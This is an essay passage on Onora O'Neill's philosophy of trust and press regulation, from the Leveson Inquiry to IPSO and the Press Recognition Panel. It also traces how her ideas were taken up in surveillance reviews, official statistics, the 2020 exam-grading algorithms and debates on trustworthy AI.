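O'Neill gave her fullest answer to the defenders of an unrestricted press in a lecture in Oxford in November 2011, published as *The rights of journalism and the needs of audiences* (2013). She asks how much freedom each of the classic arguments for press freedom would justify.

John Milton argued in 1644 that Parliament should not license books, because truth would win in "a free and open encounter" with falsehood. O'Neill replies that truth often loses, and cites the philosopher Bernard Williams's point that universities and courts regulate speech quite closely because they are trying to find the truth. Milton's argument therefore counts against censorship but gives newspapers no right to neglect evidence. The argument is also too narrow, since it does not cover stories, horoscopes and other material that makes no serious claim to truth.

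John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that individuals should be free to express themselves unless they are likely to harm others. O'Neill accepts this for individuals, but says that a media company has no self to express and has far more power over other people's lives. Nobody thinks a company may invent its accounts as self-expression. She adds that if newspapers had the same right to free expression as individuals, they would not have to give individuals space for their opinions, so a right meant to protect the weak would help powerful institutions exclude them.

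O'Neill prefers an argument from democracy, that citizens need a free press to understand public affairs and judge them for themselves. The argument covers entertainment and opinion as well as news, but it justifies press freedom only so far as the press communicates in ways its audience can understand and assess.

The sharp line between individuals and organisations is open to question, because individuals write newspapers. Lord Justice Leveson, the judge who led the inquiry, raised a version of this objection with O'Neill at the hearing. He said that doctors and lawyers need a licence to practise, whereas journalists are only exercising together a right of free speech that each already has. O'Neill agreed that nobody should license journalists, but replied that scientists are heavily regulated without needing a licence, and that if journalism is "only a trade", the state readily regulates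 trades. Her reply answers the point about licences better than the point about free speech, since citizens who start a newsletter together do not obviously lose their rights by forming a company.

### Remedies short of censorship

The 2002 lectures contained no real plan for the press, but O'Neill (2008) supplied one in *Conceptions of Press Freedom in a Globalising World*. Newspapers could voluntarily separate reporting from comment, correct mistakes prominently, publish what they had paid for stories, and give people a right of reply as prominent as the original claim. O'Neill still preferred self-regulation, if the press would take it seriously, and thought persistent abuse would eventually justify a statute.

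By 2012 she had lost patience with the press's own body, the Press Complaints Commission, which had failed to detect widespread crime by journalists, including the hacking of people's voicemail. O'Neill (2012) told Leveson in *Written evidence from Prof Onora O'Neill* that only a regulator with a basis in statute could investigate and punish. She said it should be independent of government and business, and its code should bind at least the media organisations with the largest audiences or turnovers. It should regulate the process of journalism but have no power to require or forbid the publication of any content.

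The code would require publishers to be open about six things: payments they receive, payments they make, the interests of their owners and journalists, their errors, their sources, and how they select readers' comments. At the hearing O'Neill mentioned a journalist who had praised the houses in a London square without telling readers that the writer owned two of them and was selling one. Journalists could keep sources secret in genuine investigations, and she gave the Watergate reporting as a model because it was accurate and the public needed to know.

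O'Neill can ask for this much transparency and still be a critic of it, because these disclosures are short and specific and help readers decide whether to believe a story. She had always accepted openness for that purpose.

O'Neill's distinction between regulating process and regulating content is harder to defend. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that a medicine is deadly and refuses to correct the story. A regulator cannot punish the refusal without judging that the story was false, and cannot order a correction without dictating some of what the paper prints. O'Neill wanted errors corrected but did not explain how a regulator with no power over content would enforce this. She could reply that libel courts already decide whether published claims are true, and that judging a story after publication is very different from vetting it beforehand. That seems right, but it would require her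 to accept some regulation of content.

### A lever for governments

Editors' most serious objection is that any enforceable standard gives politicians a way to influence the press. Even if the first law is harmless, a later government could amend it or put its friends in charge. Leveson asked O'Neill whether statutory backing might let Parliament interfere where it shouldn't. She answered that Parliament was "perfectly able" to keep itself out and could write an explicit ban on censorship into the law. In a Lords debate the previous July, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Media* (2011), she had pointed to the BBC, which is stringently regulated but has a high reputation for independence.

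Neither reply fully meets the objection. A later Parliament can remove anything written into a statute, and the BBC depends on a charter and a licence fee that governments periodically renegotiate. But unaccountable power is also a problem when legislators are afraid to criticise newspapers. O'Neill described members of a Commons committee who had said publicly that they had kept quiet about the press because they feared newspapers would turn their private lives upside down.

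### What came of the Leveson Inquiry

Leveson thanked O'Neill for starting a debate in 2002 that had led, "by a somewhat torturous route", to his inquiry. This was generous, since the immediate cause was the hacking scandal, which another newspaper, the Guardian, had done most to expose. The University of Cambridge's *O'Neill 1*, written to show the influence of her research, says that Leveson's report endorsed her six kinds of openness and her view that journalists should normally identify their sources. He was more cautious than she was about the structure of regulation. In November 2012 he recommended that the press set up its own independent regulator, which publishers could choose to join, and that a law provide for an outside body to check that the regulator met certain standards.

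The prime minister, David Cameron, did not want a press law of this kind. In 2013 the main parties agreed to set up the checking body by Royal Charter, a formal grant from the Crown, and Parliament required a two-thirds majority in each House to change it. Some journalists said this shackled the press. O'Neill told King's Review that the metaphor might suit a state body with power to censor, which nobody had proposed. She at first thought the charter odd, but came to see some merit in requiring a large majority to tamper with it. That requirement is a better answer to the worry about later governments than the one she had given Leveson. In February 2014 she described the public argument as a "massive but pretty confused conversation" (LSE, *Ethics and the Media*, 2014).

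Most of the industry ignored the new system. In 2014 publishers replaced the Press Complaints Commission with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which covers most of the country's newspapers. IPSO states on its *News & analysis* page that it does not intend to seek recognition under the charter. The charter created the Press Recognition Panel as its checking body, and the panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025) confirms that IPSO's rival, Impress, is the only recognised regulator.

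Parliament had meant to push publishers into the system. Under a 2013 law, a publisher outside a recognised regulator could have had to pay the legal costs of people who sued it, even if the publisher won. Ministers never brought this provision into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. Although politicians have so far mostly given up their power over the press, the editors' fear may still have been justified, because the strongest incentive was never tried.

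The argument resumed in 2026, when the government published a green paper, or consultation document, on the media. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP statement on the Government's Media Green Paper* (2026) reports that the Culture Secretary had questioned how few complaints IPSO upholds and why it has never fined a publisher. In August, PoliticsHome's opinion article *Democracy depends on a trusted press but self-regulation isn't working* (2026) called IPSO unfit for purpose in its current form. Opponents of the charter system still speak of state control. Hacked Off campaigns for tougher press regulation, and its *IPSO ties itself in knots over Telegraph complaint* describes a Telegraph article that accused the group of wanting state control. In October, the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP launches Call for Information on the effectiveness and independence of press regulation* (2026) asked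 for fresh evidence on how well press regulation works.

IPSO's own figures look better. *IPSO Annual Report*, a news report on its work in 2025, states that it resolved more than two-thirds of the complaints it investigated in the public's favour. But it investigated only 555 out of 6,534 complaints and enquiries. Many of the rest may have been groundless or outside its remit, so the low proportion doesn't prove that it is failing. O'Neill would probably object to judging a regulator by its complaints figures. She told Leveson that complaints procedures can help wronged individuals but cannot secure a public good. Readers who can't tell that a story is false are also unlikely to complain about it.

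## How the lectures are used in technology governance

O'Neill said little about computers in 2002, before smartphones and social media were in wide use. Even so, people who write about surveillance, official statistics and AI often cite her. Some use arguments from the lectures, but many of the phrases they quote date from about ten years later.

### Two reports on surveillance

In June 2015 David Anderson, then Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, published *A Question of Trust*, a 373-page report on the state's powers to intercept communications. Just Security, an American website on law and security, counted five principles and 124 recommendations in it for a new surveillance law. There is little sign that Anderson took more than the title from O'Neill, and he may not have taken even that, since the phrase is ordinary English. The report's official web page does not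 mention her. Where Anderson explains how the public can trust secret agencies, his notes refer to a court judgment and a minister's speech from 1984, but not to the lectures.

Anderson's reasoning also differs from O'Neill's. He wrote that powerful institutions must behave well and that there must also be ways to verify that they have. In 1984 the government had thought it sufficient to appoint a reviewer whose reputation would lend authority to conclusions drawn from unpublished evidence, but Anderson thought this was no longer enough. O'Neill agrees that people need evidence before they trust, but she adds that every check ends with somebody trusting the checker. Surveillance is a clear example, because the public cannot inspect a warrant against a terrorist suspect and has to rely on the judge or official who can.

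O'Neill sat on the panel that produced the other review of that summer, *A Democratic Licence to Operate*, for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. Other members included the historian Peter Hennessy and David Omand, a former director of the eavesdropping agency GCHQ. The panel accepted that intelligence agencies need some secrecy, provided they keep it to a minimum and answer to democratic institutions. This fits O'Neill's view in 2002 that secrecy does less harm than deception, but the report was a joint work, so it is not good evidence of her own opinions.

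### Questions to ask of a number

The statistician David Spiegelhalter has probably done more than anyone to turn O'Neill's ideas into practical advice. In *Trust in numbers* (2017), his presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society, he credits O'Neill with pointing out in the lectures that polls ask about trust too vaguely and that people rely on institutions they say they don't trust. He adds the example of a survey of 1,500 British adults, in which 59% largely or completely trusted university scientists as a source of information about medical research, but 32% trusted scientists at drug companies. Spiegelhalter thinks the company scientists arguably produce the more trustworthy analyses, because regulators make them specify their methods in advance.

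Most of the address concerns how statistics change as they pass from researchers to the public. A Swedish study found that people of higher socio-economic position had a higher risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour. The press release linked the tumours to education, and the Daily Mirror reported in its headline that going to university increases the risk. According to another headline, binge-watching television "could kill you". In the study behind it, people who watched more than five hours a night were 2.5 times as likely to die from a blood clot in the lung as those who watched less than two and a half. But there were only 13 such deaths in 158,000 person-years, so a viewer could expect to watch for about 12,000 years before dying this way.

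Spiegelhalter suggests asking about the number itself, the conclusions people draw from it and the way they communicate it. The ratio in the television study could be correct. The conclusion drawn from it is weaker, because people who watch television all evening may differ from others in many ways. The headline communicates the ratio badly because it leaves out how rare the deaths were.

In 2002 O'Neill treated deliberate deception as the main threat to trust, whereas Spiegelhalter thinks fabrication is fairly rare and worries more about exaggeration and selective reporting. He finds support in O'Neill's 2013 TED talk, where she warned that a focus on policing fraud sets too low a standard.

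### Competence, honesty and reliability

Spiegelhalter cites the same talk as the source of O'Neill's best-known formula, that to be trustworthy is to be competent, honest and reliable. People often credit the formula to the Reith Lectures, but 2013 is the earliest date the evidence supports. The lectures do contain the ideas behind it. O'Neill's patient who trusts a doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack is judging competence, her attack on deceivers is about honesty, and Socrates' listeners could learn over time whether he was reliable.

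The lectures also support O'Neill's advice to stop trying to increase trust, although the slogan came later. Spiegelhalter put the advice on a slide in *Making statistics accessible, useable and assessable* (2017), beside the alternative of demonstrating trustworthiness. Holly Rodgers, a doctoral student who reviewed research on trust for the UK's statistics regulator, quotes the blunt version from O'Neill's TED talk: "The aim to have more trust is a stupid aim". O'Neill was milder in her fourth lecture in 2002, which the PHG Foundation (2023), a health policy think tank, quotes as warning against "a blind rush to place more trust".

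### Questions to ask of an algorithm

In *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (2020), Spiegelhalter distinguishes claims made about an algorithm from claims made by it. For example, if a company advertises that its software finds 95% of tumours, that is a claim about the algorithm, and the company is responsible for it. The software's report that a particular patient has a 70% chance of having a tumour is a claim made by the algorithm. One test of such claims is calibration, which here means that about seven in ten of the patients given a figure of 70% should turn out to have a tumour.

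Spiegelhalter proposes four phases of testing, modelled on drug trials. Developers first run the algorithm on stored cases and then compare it with human experts. The third phase is a controlled trial of what happens when people use it, and the fourth is monitoring in routine use.

An old trial that Spiegelhalter described in *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018), a talk to machine-learning researchers, shows why the third phase matters. The trial tested a program for diagnosing severe abdominal pain with 40 junior doctors in accident and emergency over 29 months. Some worked as usual, some filled in a form that required an initial diagnosis, and others used both the form and the computer. The program was right only 64% of the time, and less than half the time when it diagnosed appendicitis. It very rarely corrected a doctor's mistake. Yet among patients whose pain had no specific cause,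 admissions and operations fell by more than 45%. Spiegelhalter attributes this to the forms and the computer encouraging junior doctors to commit themselves to a diagnosis. The claim that introducing the program reduced operations was true, even though its diagnoses were often wrong.

The talk also described how Addenbrooke's hospital, in Cambridge, narrowly missed the top star rating of three stars. Its chief executive blamed delayed discharges and cancelled operations. After a lot of manual work, Spiegelhalter found that the hospital would have got its third star if four more of its 417 junior doctors had complied with a limit on working hours. Compliance would then have been 94.7%, which rounds to 95%, enough to earn a point. The rating followed fixed rules, but apparently even the head of the hospital couldn't tell why it had missed the third star.

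Spiegelhalter's remedy is to explain an algorithm at several levels. Predict, a tool that estimates survival after breast cancer surgery, has five: a short verbal summary, graphs and numbers, a written account of the methods, the mathematics, and the code. A patient can use the first two, and a statistician can check the rest. He connects this with O'Neill's "intelligent openness". His address traces the requirements of intelligent openness to a 2012 Royal Society report, so they too are later than the lectures. When CCIMI, a Cambridge mathematics institute, advertised one of his talks, it described her idea more narrowly, as a concern with whether algorithms can show their workings. O'Neill asks for more, since people may see the workings and still be unable to follow them.

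### The statistics regulator's test

The Office for Statistics Regulation oversees official statistics in the UK and judges them by their trustworthiness, quality and value. Its *Code of Practice for Statistics Edition 2.0* ties trustworthiness to the people and organisations that produce the figures, quality to data and methods, and value to society's need for information. *Covid-19* (Humpherson, 2021), a lecture by the head of the regulator, explains trustworthiness as a set of commitments that do not suit the producer's short-term interests. For example, if a department has to publish its figures on a date fixed in advance, ministers cannot hold back bad news until after an election.

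Humpherson also describes what the regulator does when figures mislead. In the spring of 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, set a target of 100,000 Covid tests a day. Officials counted a test when they posted the kit, whether or not anyone used it. The regulator complained that the aim seemed to be showing the largest possible number, and the department greatly improved its reporting.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's three-part test resembles O'Neill's ideas, but the evidence that it came from them is circumstantial. Spiegelhalter presented her ideas at one of the regulator's events in November 2017, about three months before the second edition of the code was published. Humpherson discusses a lecture of hers on digital communication, but does not credit her when he explains the test, which he calls "sociotechnical". A post by the regulator on trustworthiness quotes the investor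 Warren Buffett instead. The clearest link is in a guest post for the regulator, where Spiegelhalter names the Reith Lectures and says he feels he is "channelling Baroness O'Neill" when he presents the test. This is good evidence that she influenced him, but he does not say where the regulator got the test.

O'Neill took a direct part in one campaign over official statistics. In 2017 she was one of 114 people who signed a letter to The Times against letting ministers and advisers see figures before the public did. The same number of people had early access to labour market statistics at the time. The practice ended that July.

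The guest post came after the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0* (2025). Spiegelhalter welcomed the code's new standards for the public use of statistics, which are based on "intelligent transparency", a term he attributes to O'Neill. The Office defines this as an open, clear and accessible approach, and wants it to be the default so that public bodies build trust in their figures and in the policies based on them. O'Neill has a slightly different purpose, which is to enable people to judge whether a policy deserves trust, and some may decide that it doesn't.

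### The exam grades of 2020

When Covid closed schools in 2020, the four nations of the UK cancelled their summer exams and used statistical models to award grades. The models combined teachers' predictions and rankings of pupils with past results. The grades caused an outcry when they came out in August, and all four nations replaced them with the grades schools had submitted.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's review of what went wrong, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, found that the officials had acted with honesty and integrity. But they had a lot of confidence that the models could predict one exact grade for each pupil in each subject, and hadn't fully explained the uncertainty. They published the full method only on results day, after limited challenge from outside statisticians. They checked the results mostly in aggregate and expected appeals to deal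 with individual errors.

This upset people because a model that relies on a school's past results may predict its results well overall and still be wrong about individual pupils. If nobody at the school has got an A in chemistry for years, the model may deny an A to the one pupil who would have earned it. She cannot show that the model is wrong about her, because she never sat the exam. By O'Neill's later formula, the officials were honest, but it is doubtful whether any model could have done the job competently.

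The regulator was worried that a backlash would make public bodies reluctant to use models. O'Neill would first ask whether this model deserved the public's confidence. The review partly addresses that question by recommending more outside challenge and advising ministers that a model may not be the best approach. For 2021, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". Pupils then had to rely on their teachers' judgement, although in 2020 some schools had submitted grades that differed significantly from their past results.

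The regulators had also checked whether the models widened the gaps between richer and poorer pupils and found that they did not, but many people still thought the results unfair to poorer pupils. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, quotes O'Neill's passage on university admissions to show how a fair procedure and a fair outcome can conflict. If 100 pupils from private schools and 100 from state schools apply to a university, and 40 of the first group and 20 of the second reach the pass mark, a single pass mark admits twice as many private pupils. Admitting 30 from each group requires two different pass marks. The arithmetic is the same when a computer applies the pass mark, so the passage supports Lawrence's use of it, though it does not establish which kind of fairness should take priority.

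### Does the public need to judge AI for itself?

Cambridge University's Trust & Technology Initiative, a research network, reprinted long excerpts from the lectures in a 2018 booklet. The excerpts serve as a general introduction to trust and fill more than twenty pages, followed by much shorter pieces by Cambridge researchers. The PHG Foundation's report on medical AI whose workings are hard to explain uses O'Neill's fourth lecture to support two specific claims. The first is that transparency often means publishing a mass of information without considering who will read it, and the second is that seeking trust without trustworthiness is harmful.

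Knowles and Richards (2021), who do not cite O'Neill, take a rather different view in *The Sanction of Authority*. They argue that most people are subject to AI rather than users of it, often without knowing. Someone whose bank turns down her loan application may not know that software made the decision. Even if she knew, she could not check every such system she meets. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public needs expert auditors with the power to reject harmful systems, and that these auditors should work from detailed documentation written for them. They even think that explaining to the public how AI works could reduce trust, because it would imply that people have to understand the technology to be safe.

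O'Neill could accept much of this. She too wanted independent experts to judge professionals, and she admitted that parents cannot repeat the trials of a vaccine. Knowles and Richards also give a reason why people's actions, her favourite evidence of trust, would not be good evidence of whether they trust AI. People who distrust tap water can buy bottled water, but they can't easily avoid software that banks, employers and governments use to make decisions about them.

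Knowles and Richards differ from O'Neill on what the public needs to know about the auditors. They say that people trust an institution when its representatives visibly uphold its rules, for example by displaying certificates or announcing that they have withdrawn a harmful system. They want real audits behind these signals, but a weak regulator can display certificates too. On O'Neill's view, the loan applicant would need evidence that a weak regulator could not easily produce, such as a record of which systems the regulator had rejected and why, and who had paid for the audits. Assessing this evidence would demand far less of her than understanding the software. Knowles and Richards also believe that trying to earn trust makes organisations more trustworthy. That may be true when the public can tell a good audit from a bad one, but otherwise an organisation can gain trust more easily by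 just looking trustworthy.

### O'Neill on digital communication

O'Neill developed her own views on technology in later work, including *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), a lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy. She returns to Socrates' complaint about writing in Plato's *Phaedrus* and explains when online ratings are useful. Consumer rankings help people place trust only if a representative sample of customers has rated a standardised product. Ratings from a thousand randomly chosen owners of the same kettle can be useful. Reviews of a surgeon are a poor guide by this rule, because patients choose whether to write one and each had a different operation.

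Humpherson summarises another O'Neill lecture, "Ethical Communication in a Digital Age", in which she argued that people use digital technologies less to inform than to grab attention and manipulate. She also thought public debate concentrates on rules, such as those protecting free expression and privacy, and neglects ethical standards such as truthfulness and the responsible use of evidence.

O'Neill's book *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication* (2022) takes up the same problem. Digital technology lets people amplify or suppress content and choose who sees it, often anonymously. This makes it much harder to trace a claim to its source, the remedy she proposed in 2002. If a campaign sends one promise to pensioners and the opposite promise to students, neither group sees the contradiction, and journalists may not see it either.

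### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

O'Neill's formula is hard to apply to AI. A machine can be competent and reliable, but honesty seems to require a speaker who could have chosen to lie. A thermometer that always shows the right temperature isn't honest. Baier's account of trust leads to a similar conclusion, since the owner of a broken thermometer is disappointed but not betrayed. Knowles and Richards call it "oddly anthropomorphic" to credit machines with benevolence and integrity.

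A common reply is that questions about whether an AI system is trustworthy are really about the people and institutions behind it. The statistics regulator's code similarly assigns trustworthiness to the producers of official figures. Knowles and Richards note that other researchers have questioned this reply. Knowles and Richards themselves look beyond the developers to the whole system of rules and enforcement.

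The reply is right about who is to blame. If a company knows that its software misses tumours and advertises it as accurate, the company has deceived people, and it would be odd to accuse the software. But a doctor who knows that the developers are honest still doesn't know whether to rely on the software. The exam regulators were honest, and their models still failed. Developers may also be unable to predict how a complex system will behave in a new hospital, so even their sincere assurances may be weak evidence without tests. The doctor therefore needs evidence about the system's performance as well as about its makers.

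It is harder to say whether an AI system could itself intend to mislead. If it could, the demand for honesty would apply to it directly, but the company would still be accountable for what it told customers about the system.
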